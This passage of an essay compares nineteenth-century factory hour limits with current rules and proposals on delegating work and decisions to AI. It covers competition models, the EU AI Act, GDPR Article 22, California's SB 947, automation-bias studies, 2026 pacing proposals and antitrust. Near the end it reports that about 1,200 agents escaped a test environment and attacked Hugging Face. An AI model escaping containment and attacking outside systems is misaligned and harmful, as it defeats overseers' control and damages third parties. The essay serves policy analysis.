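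Fear of competition from countries outside the convention cannot fully explain Britain's refusal. Austria and Italy had ratified conditionally by 1925, according to Hansard (1925), and Britain could have done the same. If each of the main industrial countries had made its ratification depend on the others, the limit would have bound them all at once. Britain did not try this, which suggests that ministers objected to the rule itself or did not trust other countries to enforce it. Governments now discussing common limits on AI could use conditional ratification too.

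Conditional ratification does not protect against a country that joins and then fails to enforce the rule. Shaw complained that ministers repeatedly cast doubt on whether France would enforce it. He had visited cotton mills in eastern France and found them working the same hours as a Lancashire mill on full time, but other governments could not easily check this themselves. They had to rely on French inspectors, as British mill owners had once relied on Horner.

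### Why hours were harder than matches

| Rule | Cost of complying | Could officials check the goods? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White phosphorus ban, 1906 | Low, because a substitute existed | Yes | 23 countries by 1924 |
| Ban on women's night work, 1906 | Low in most countries | No | 11 of 13 signatories ratified |
| Eight-hour day, 1919 | High in some trades | No | 14 ratifications by 1930, five of them conditional |
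| American child-labour limits, 1916 | High where mills relied on children | No | Struck down in 1918, restored in 1938 |

The treaty on women's night work shows that countries could accept a rule they could not check at the border, provided it cost them little. In the match trade, a substitute kept costs down, since manufacturers could obey the ban and go on selling matches. Owners who lost the extra hours of work had no such substitute. They might recover some of the output with faster machines or a second shift, but both cost money.

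Manufacturers feared rivals more when a rule was expensive to obey. A manufacturer loses little if a foreign competitor ignores a rule that costs almost nothing to follow, but if the rule adds several per cent to his costs, a single large country outside the agreement can take much of his trade. Congress could deal with this in 1938 because a federal law bound every state, including those whose representatives had voted against it, whereas the ILO could bind only the countries that agreed.

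None of these rules both imposed a high cost and covered goods that officials could check. They therefore cannot show whether the hours convention would have succeeded if customs officers had been able to identify cloth made in a ten-hour day.

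## Why competing firms hand work and decisions to AI

Several recent writers argue that competition pushes firms to delegate to AI, much as the mill owners said it shaped their own decisions. A firm that keeps people on a task that AI can do more cheaply or faster has higher costs or slower service than rivals that use AI, so even managers who would rather keep their staff may replace them.

Competition may push firms to hand AI decisions as well as routine work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that insisted on close human oversight would then fall behind. Oversight may also become harder to pay for. Bastani and Cachon, cited in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), found that motivating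 people to oversee AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable. One likely reason is that a checker who almost never finds a mistake has little incentive to keep looking.

### From firms' choices to a loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. In the United States, pay makes up about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Workers spend their wages, which gives firms a reason to make what people want. People also steer firms deliberately, for example through strikes and boycotts, but a strike is a weak threat to an employer who can replace the strikers with AI.

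The argument begins with a firm that replaces workers because AI costs less, works without rest and faces fewer taxes and rules than human labour. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, they and their employers invest less in learning it, which makes the next replacement easier. Wages shrink as a share of income, so ordinary consumers have less influence over what firms produce. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages depends less on its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do now. Firms that profit from AI can also spend some of the money lobbying against limits on it.

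This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system followed its instructions. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but lose influence over the economy. In the worse one, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues support this account with historical comparisons but do not estimate how likely it is. One objection is that governments could tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state just when the state stopped depending on them. This is a real risk but not a certainty. Democracies already support many pensioners without taking away their votes, although working taxpayers pay for much of that support.

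They also discuss limits on AI, but expect most to be stopgaps. The more a limit cuts profits, the more reason firms have to evade it, and countries without limits could become the most powerful economies.

### Five firms and their customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe how replacing workers with AI also harms the firms. Workers are customers too, so a firm that replaces them saves their wages but reduces spending on its own and its rivals' goods.

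A simplified example with invented figures shows the problem. Each of five firms can save 10 by automating one unit of work. Doing so reduces demand by 30, but the five firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automates bears only 6 of it. The table gives one firm's gain or loss.

| Rivals that automate | If the firm holds back | If the firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | −6 | −2 |
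| 2 | −12 | −8 |
| 3 | −18 | −14 |
| 4 | −24 | −20 |

A firm is always 4 better off if it automates, but each firm that does so leaves the group as a whole 20 worse off. If all five automate, each is 20 worse off than if none had. The mills in the two-mill table face the same problem.

If there were only two firms, each would lose 15 from the demand it destroyed by automating, so neither would automate to save 10. Competition makes the problem worse because more of the damage a firm causes falls on others.

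### The full model

The model has *N* identical firms, and one worker does each task at first. All the firms choose once, simultaneously, what share of their tasks to give to AI, and they know exactly how this will affect demand. Automating a task saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so the cost of handing over the next task rises with the share *a* that a firm has already automated, and equals *k* × *a*.

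Each automated task also removes *d* from spending on the firms' goods, where *d* is the worker's net loss of income (the lost wage minus any income from new jobs or benefits) times the share of income that workers spend on these goods. The *N* firms divide sales equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only *d*/*N*.

A firm acting alone keeps automating until automating one more task would cost it as much as it would gain, which happens when the share of tasks automated reaches (*s* − *d*/*N*)/*k*. Firms choosing together would count the whole loss of demand and stop at (*s* − *d*)/*k*. The gap is *d*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, provided both shares lie between zero and one. It is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss itself.

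Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with seven firms and AI that costs 30 per cent of the wage. Workers spend half their income on the firms' goods, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost wages. If the wage is 100 and *k* is also 100, a firm saves 70 on each task. The displaced worker loses 70 of income and so spends 35 less on the firms' goods, of which the firm that automated the task bears 5. The formulas then give these results for each original job:

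| | Tasks automated | Owners' gain over no automation | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Firms choose together | 35% | 6.1 | 75.5 |
| Firms compete | 65% | 1.6 | 54.5 |

Competition costs the owners about three-quarters of what they could have gained, but they still earn slightly more than they would without AI. The outcome is worse in the five-firm example because automation there destroys more demand than it saves in costs.

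### Which policies close the gap?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies against this gap. The next table applies their formulas to the seven firms.

| Policy | Firms automate | Best joint share | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers receive almost all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
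| Retraining doubles the income that displaced workers recover | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Six of the seven firms agree to restrain themselves | 40% (the six) | 35% | 5 |
| Tax of 30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income adds the same amount to demand however much a firm automates, so it does not change the firm's choice. A tax on profits takes the same proportion of whatever the firm earns, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Retraining helps because workers who find new jobs keep spending, which also makes more automation worthwhile for firms as a group.

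Sharing profits with workers does little because they spend much of the money elsewhere or with rival firms. No firm would volunteer for it either, since a firm would get back only about 7p in sales for every £1 it gave its workers. An agreement among six firms comes close to the best result, but a member that broke it and automated 65 per cent of its tasks would gain about 3 per original job, and the others could not easily detect the breach.

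The tax works because it charges each firm for the damage it does to the other six. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only such a tax can correct the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because they did not test a legal cap on automation, the nearest equivalent to the Factory Acts' limits on working hours.

### A cap or a tax?

In the seven-firm example, a cap of 35 per cent would have the same effect on automation as the tax. Every firm would want to automate more than 35 per cent of its tasks, so every firm would stop at the cap.

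Owners would much prefer the cap, which would let them keep the full gain of 6.1 per original job. Under the tax they would pay 10.5 per original job and end up 4.4 worse off than with no automation, unless the government returned the money. They would also be worse off than under unregulated competition. If the government spent the revenue on displaced workers, some of it would come back to the firms as sales. Still, firms that supported a common limit might oppose a tax meant to achieve the same result.

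The tax works better than a cap when AI gets cheaper. If the cost of AI falls from 30 to 20, the share of tasks that firms should automate for the best joint result rises to 45 per cent. Firms paying the same tax of 30 would automate exactly that share, but a cap of 35 per cent would be too strict. A tax also suits firms with different costs. If one firm could hand over tasks at half the usual cost, the group would do best if that firm automated 70 per cent of its tasks, and the same tax would lead it to do so.

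A cap works better than a tax when AI produces more per task than a worker does. The higher output gives firms an extra reason to automate, because it lets them take customers from one another. These gains cancel out when every firm automates, so the share of tasks that is best for the firms jointly to automate does not change in the model. The 35 per cent cap would therefore still be right, but a tax of 30 would be too low.

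Either policy requires measuring how much of a firm's work AI does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that a tax authority could use payroll records, purchasing records and compulsory reports. But tasks are harder to count than hours, and firms could redraw jobs to change the count. A new firm that used AI from the start would have no earlier workforce for comparison.

### What the result depends on

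The result depends most on the assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products, which few do. If they spent 2 per cent, the gap would almost disappear, with the seven firms automating 69.8 per cent of their tasks when competing and 68.6 per cent when choosing together.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas respond that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers also spend less on everything else. This is true, but firms in other industries then lose most of the sales, so a rule for one industry would do little for the profits of the firms it bound. A common rule would have to cover much of the economy to make firms better off, whereas Fielden hoped that a law for the textile mills alone would relieve their owners.

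The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' goods. If they spent half, as workers do with their income, the saving of 70 on each task would create 35 of new demand and replace what the displaced worker had spent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research showing that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, so some demand is probably still lost, though any spending by owners reduces the loss.

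If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, automation would increase demand, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely in the near future because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They also find that falling wages would narrow the gap without closing it, and that new firms entering the market could widen it.

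The claim that everybody loses is based only on money incomes and profits, and leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. In the basic model, firms sell the same quantity however much they automate, so weaker demand lowers the price and customers gain part of what firms lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates customers' gains when AI also raises output.

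### Who bears the harm?

Even in this model, workers lose more than owners. When the seven firms automate 65 per cent of their tasks instead of 35 per cent, owners lose 4.5 per original job and workers lose 21. The firms have a collective-action problem, but over four-fifths of the loss falls on workers, who are outside it.

Owners and workers would therefore want different limits. Owners would do best with 35 per cent of tasks automated, while workers' money income would be highest with none. Lancashire masters and workers similarly disagreed in 1832 over how many hours the working day should have.

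In *Gradual Disempowerment*, outsiders bear more of the harm. Workers and citizens lose income and influence, while the firms that replace them may profit for years. Owners could eventually lose control as well, but they have little reason to ask for a limit now, because that loss is distant and shared with everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to lobby against regulation. If Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right that firms share the loss, some firms should instead be willing to support a rule that binds their competitors, although they might resist a tax.

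### Shorter hours and doubts about national rules

In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) asks why firms do not use higher productivity to shorten the working week. In his model, a firm whose workers become more productive can either cut their hours and produce as much as before, or keep their hours the same and produce more.

Suppose five equal firms share a market worth 1,000, and productivity doubles. Each firm's labour costs 60 at full hours and 30 at half hours. The figures are invented but follow Dasdan's formulas.

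| | Firm's earnings |
|---|---|
| All five halve their hours | 170 |
| All five keep full hours | 140 |
| The firm keeps full hours while the others halve theirs | 273 |
| The firm halves its hours while the others keep theirs | 81 |

In Dasdan's model, each of the five firms keeps full hours whatever the others do, although all would earn more if they all halved them. But Dasdan inconsistently assumes both that workers keep their full wages when hours fall and that firms' labour costs fall with the hours. If the firms kept paying full wages, each would earn 140 whether they all halved their hours or all kept them. Workers would gain from a common rule, but firms would have no reason to ask for one. Dasdan notes that prices would probably fall if every firm produced more. Halving hours together might therefore still raise profits, by keeping prices higher for customers.

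He doubts that national rules can solve the problem, because production can move to countries with weaker ones. He cites a Finnish study by Böckerman and Maliranta, which found that foreign trade led plants to close if they paid out a large share of their income as wages. The study is about wages rather than limits on hours, so it supports his argument only indirectly.

Dasdan's evidence on working hours is more encouraging than his conclusion. Germans work about 1,350 hours a year and Americans about 1,800, and he attributes much of Europe's shorter working time to regulation and strong unions, though part-time work can also lower the average. He takes Europe's slower growth as a sign that limits are costly, while accepting that it has several causes, and the many exceptions in France's 35-hour law as a sign that limits erode. National rules may still give workers more free time for decades,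 even if they are expensive and incomplete.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly worry that if only one country taxed automation, firms might move their automated work abroad. They suggest international coordination or border charges like those some governments use for carbon emissions. Border charges would be hard to apply to services delivered over the internet, such as customer support.

### Do firms adopt AI because their rivals do?

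None of these three papers measures whether a rival's use of AI makes a firm more likely to adopt it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 article by Li, Huang and Shi for the claim that competitive pressure speeds up adoption. But elsewhere they say the article found that firms invest in AI automation when they face scrutiny over labour issues, which is a different kind of pressure from competition.

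They also report several recent cases. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of those jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI. These announcements are evidence that some firms expect AI to save money, but not that their rivals forced them to act. Executives may also find it easier to attribute job cuts to new technology than to admit they hired too many people.

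Estimates of what AI could do are also weak evidence of adoption. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite one suggesting that about 80 per cent of American workers have jobs with some tasks that language models could affect. It does not show how many employers have found it profitable to hand those tasks to AI.

Slow adoption would not by itself show that firms face no competitive pressure to automate. If handing over tasks cost the seven firms twice as much, each would automate about 33 per cent of its tasks instead of 65, and a firm that refused to automate any would still lose money by refusing. But where AI costs more to install and supervise than it saves, a firm loses nothing by waiting, and firms that automate too early are at a competitive disadvantage.

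Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for falling profits in industries where many firms lay off workers at once, such as customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They accept that layoffs are not yet large or fast enough for this effect to show. Profits could also fall simply because firms that automate cut their prices and take customers from those that do not. A better test would compare firms whose closest rivals had adopted AI with similar firms in the same trade whose closest rivals had not, and would track customers' spending separately from each firm's market share.

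## Rules on AI delegation and calls for common limits

The Factory Acts capped the hours that protected persons could work. Most of the closest laws today require a person to supervise or check certain decisions that AI systems make about people, and few cap how much work a firm can give to AI.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law, Article 22 | Organisations making important decisions about people | No decision by machine alone, with exceptions | May 2018 | Data-protection authorities and courts |
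| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developers and users of high-risk AI systems | Trained people who can override the system | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products | National market surveillance authorities |
| California's SB 947 | Employers | A person who corroborates AI-led discipline and dismissals | July 2027 | Labor commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors |

In 2026 several AI companies also called for common limits. Their proposals focused more on developing stronger AI than on how ordinary firms use AI.

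### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. At work, these include systems that choose between job applicants, allocate tasks according to workers' past behaviour, monitor performance, or help to decide promotions and dismissals. The Act classes them as high-risk because they may affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights, according to a passage quoted in *European Union*, a study by AIPOWW, a research observatory on AI at work.

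The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for firms that use the systems. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. If a firm has reason to think a system poses a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the authorities.

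Neither article requires the overseer to check every decision. The Act requires this only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

A firm cannot avoid the high-risk category just by having a manager approve the result. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the test is whether the system materially influences the decision, even if a person formally makes it. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a ride-hailing platform whose software sets each driver's pay. People formally oversee the software, but in practice it alone determines pay, and appeals rarely change anything. The Commission classes this system as high-risk. Software that only finds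 a convenient time for a job interview is exempt because it does not affect who gets the job.

The ride-hailing example also shows a weakness in the Act, which mainly tries to fix nominal oversight by requiring more oversight. Once the duties apply, the platform will need trained people with real authority over pay. A visiting official will easily confirm that these people exist, but will find it much harder to check whether they ever change a driver's pay.

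These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them six days before that date, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for employment and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The delay is meant to give businesses time to prepare while officials finish the technical standards and guidelines. The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied, so firms must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

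Workers had limited influence over the Act. AIPOWW's study notes that the European Parliament gave the lead to its committees on consumer protection and civil liberties, and concludes that this choice did not prioritise workers.

### Decisions by machine alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a more direct limit. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

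Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, firms can try to avoid it by having somebody approve whatever the machine recommends. Courts have restricted this. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed from its app over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The Amsterdam ruling came five years after the GDPR took effect and depended on drivers being willing to sue.

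The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting firms use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has also agreed a position.

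### California's No Robo Bosses Act

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that if an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate its output using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, the employer cannot use it. An employer that uses the output must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person checked the result.

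The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds from the file that the employee was on protected leave, the employer cannot act on the flag. This article gives 1 January 2027 as the start date, but TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) and the other National Law Review article give 1 July 2027.

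Because of the word "primarily", an employer who decides that the software was only one factor among several has no duty under these provisions to corroborate its output or notify the employee. The employee may then never learn that software was involved and so have no reason to complain to the officials who enforce the Act.

The Act is narrower than a bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. That bill covered hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, and would have required employers to tell workers about the software before using it. Newsom called its restrictions "overly broad", according to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025), and objected in particular to notices about "even the most innocuous tools". State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, came back with a version that dropped most of these provisions and, according to ITPro's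 *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), left out gig workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions backed the new version.

None of this stops an employer from replacing workers with AI. According to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, California's new laws mostly govern how companies use AI to manage and dismiss people. A California manager who consults no software can lawfully decide to dismiss a whole department and give its work to AI.

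Two of the other laws that Newsom signed come closer to addressing the replacement of workers. One prohibits lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. This is a common rule on AI delegation itself, but it covers only one profession, and a lawyer can presumably still let AI do most of the drafting.

The second, SB 951, applies from January 2027 to employers who already have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. If AI or other automation is wholly or substantially the cause, the notice must identify the jobs, the tasks and the type of technology. The state will publish summaries, which could provide better evidence of AI's effect on jobs than executives' announcements do. But employers can probably avoid this disclosure by blaming weak sales instead.

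### What a required reviewer changes

These rules on decisions all assume that a person will notice when the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who graded 50 breast scans using suggestions supposedly from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

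Reviewers did better at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a software fault gave staff incorrect risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

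This gives some support to California's demand for corroborating evidence. A reviewer who has to open the personnel file is more likely to find the protected leave than one who only sees the flag. But evidence alone is not enough, since the radiologists had the scans in front of them and many still followed the wrong suggestion. Neither study involved dismissals or reviewers whose employer wanted them to work quickly.

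Proper review also costs money. Suppose an employer's software flags 1,000 workers a month for discipline, and a manager paid $40 an hour needs half an hour to review each flag carefully. The reviews cost the employer $20,000 a month, compared with $333 if the manager approves each flag after 30 seconds. These figures are invented, but they show how a careful employer can have higher costs than a careless one under the same law.

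Records of how long each review took would help an inspector catch the careless employer. The inspector could also insert cases with known errors and see how many the reviewer catches. Counting how often reviewers overrule the software would not be enough, because a reviewer who never disagrees may be inattentive or may be reviewing accurate software.

### Calls to pace the frontier

AI companies made broader proposals in 2026, after staff had called for common restraint in a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

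*AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that Amodei wanted the companies building the most capable models to spend enough time testing and safeguarding them before releasing them or using them to train their successors. He did not propose a halt. Under his three-step plan, independent evaluators would first work inside the companies, with access much like an employee's. The companies would then coordinate the pace of development, and finally governments would cooperate internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

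Recent incidents made these calls more urgent. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Amodei cited the attack as evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate.

The proposals would bind a handful of AI developers. A bank could still replace its customer-support staff with a model already on sale, and so could its competitors. Slower development might delay when AI could cheaply do other jobs at the bank, but it would not reduce the pressure to use existing models.

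The proposals do concern delegation to AI within AI companies. One of Amodei's main worries was recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to develop more capable AI. A company that keeps people in charge of this research may fall behind one that does not.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies agreed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). TechRadar quotes a description of the accord as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

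### Safety or a cartel?

Some critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, compared the plan to a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

The newsletter essay *The “Safety” Cartel* (2026) explains how a safety rule could serve this purpose. A company that helps decide how safe a model must be before release also helps decide when its competitors can release theirs. The essay adds that AI firms have been accused of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

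The kind of limit a company requests would reveal more about its motives than the fact that it requests one. The leading company would lose the most from a fixed ceiling on how capable a model may be, because it would have to wait at the ceiling while others caught up. If every company instead had to slow its progress by half, their order would stay the same and the leader would keep its place for longer. Compulsory evaluators would cost a small developer more in proportion to its income than a large one.

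The companies' actions so far support both readings. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (ANI, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. A company interested only in holding back competitors had little reason to volunteer for this. But all the leaders who endorsed Amodei's idea already run large AI businesses, and a slower industry could protect them from newcomers whatever their motives.

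### Why competition law gets in the way

Amodei asked the government for a waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits, because such discussions might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns in its guide that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. The Blackburn cotton masters might face the same charge today, because they agreed with one another to shorten hours and so produced less cloth.

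If four AI developers agree to run the same tests for dangerous behaviour, each can still release its model as soon as it passes. If they agree not to release a better model before June, customers have to wait even for a model that is already safe. The second agreement looks much more like a cartel, but it may be the only one of the two that gives safety researchers time to catch up.

European law raises a similar problem. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts argues that companies may be able to discuss common safety standards, provided that they do not keep competitors out or limit output. Loupia's article mentions the 2021 case in which the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier, whereas a pacing agreement is supposed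 to make AI safer, but both restrict competition over technology.

American officials have given companies little guidance on collaborating with competitors. In December 2024 they withdrew the guidelines that described which collaborations were safe from prosecution. They asked for public comment on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have brought an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over their public calls to slow down. To win, the users will have to prove that the companies made an agreement and did not merely express similar opinions. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether safety cooperation needed special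 protection or could already be distinguished from collusion under existing law.

A law that bound every developer would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than a private agreement. American courts also generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law that restricts them all. OpenAI has asked for national rules, much as the Staffordshire potters did in their memorial, and such a request carries less legal risk than a promise among the companies.

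### The talks between the United States and China

A national rule would still not bind foreign developers. After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the talks would take place by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry also gave November as the date.

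Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one of them. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so neither side has much reason to slow down first.

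On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was established and the incident channel was still being prepared. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of AI. The report mentions no limit on how fast either country may develop AI or on what work its firms may delegate to it.

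## Which conditions of the factory case hold for AI

Limits on factory work held when several conditions came together, and no single condition explains every case.

| Condition | Where it mattered | Where the history casts doubt | Does it hold for AI delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see and count the limited practice | The fixed working day of 1850, which ended false relays | The children's limit of 1833, which had an effect although ages were hard to prove | Rarely for decisions, sometimes for whole tasks |
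| The rule binds every serious competitor | American states that feared their neighbours' mills | British cotton exports, which doubled in the 1850s against mostly unregulated rivals | For work done on the spot, but not for work sent over the internet |
| Some competitors gain or lose little | The ban on white phosphorus matches, which had a substitute | The Ten Hours Act, which most active owners opposed | For some AI developers; unknown for firms that use AI |
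| A strong group outside the industry backs it | Tory votes for the ten-hour day | May 1844, when many of those votes vanished | Partly |
| Employers still need the people it protects | Women and young persons, without whom most mills stopped | The potteries, where steam could replace the boys | Less as AI improves |
| Officials can enter, collect evidence and publish it | The inspectors of 1833 | The relay dispute, which the inspectors lost in court | On paper, but mostly untested |
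| The harm has identifiable victims whom the public will defend | The factory children in Oastler's letter | Children plaiting straw at home, whom Parliament left out | For dismissed workers, but hardly for a general loss of influence |

### Running hours and nominal reviewers

After 1850, a passer-by with a clock could often tell from a mill's running hours whether it was breaking the law. But a worker dismissed on software's recommendation can't tell from the dismissal letter whether the manager named on it spent an hour on the file or approved the recommendation without reading it.

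An inspector could at least have proved that a relay was false by watching one woman all day, but watching a manager read a file does not prove that he weighed the evidence. He will also probably read more slowly while somebody is watching.

Requiring a reviewer may even encourage delegation. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people could delegate a prediction to an algorithm or to an equally accurate person. When they had to give up the decision completely, they chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Letting them adjust its recommendation raised that share by seven percentage points. They adjusted the algorithm's recommendations less often than the person's, although the recommendations were almost identical, and their adjustments made the estimates less accurate. A manager who hesitates to use software to decide whom to dismiss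 might similarly feel safer with a reviewer in place, though such decisions differ from making estimates in an experiment.

In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green studied 41 policies that require human oversight. According to Innovation Vista's *Human in the Loop or Rubber Stamp*, he found little support for the assumption that people can meaningfully oversee automated decisions. He warned that such policies make a flawed system look legitimate and shift the blame to whoever approved the decision. A law could at least keep the blame on the firm, as the Bury magistrates did in 1843 when they fined owners for their overlookers' offences.

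Software is easier to inspect than a mill in one respect, because it can record every decision automatically. Mills running false relays kept no honest record of when each worker stopped. A rule can also change behaviour before anyone can police it well, as the 1833 limit on children's work probably did.

### What could inspectors count instead of hours?

A limit on delegation must depend on something an inspector can check without knowing what a manager was thinking. At least four measures are candidates, but firms could evade all of them.

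| Limit | What an inspector checks | How a firm could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Named tasks | Whether a person did a listed task | A person copies the AI's answer, or the firm splits or renames the task |
| Staffing minimum | Employees for every 1,000 cases | Staff sit idle or have no power to change anything |
| Logged review time | Minutes spent on each case | Reviewers leave files open while doing other work |
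| Cap on cases per reviewer | Cases decided and reviewers employed | The firm says that software played no part in the decision |

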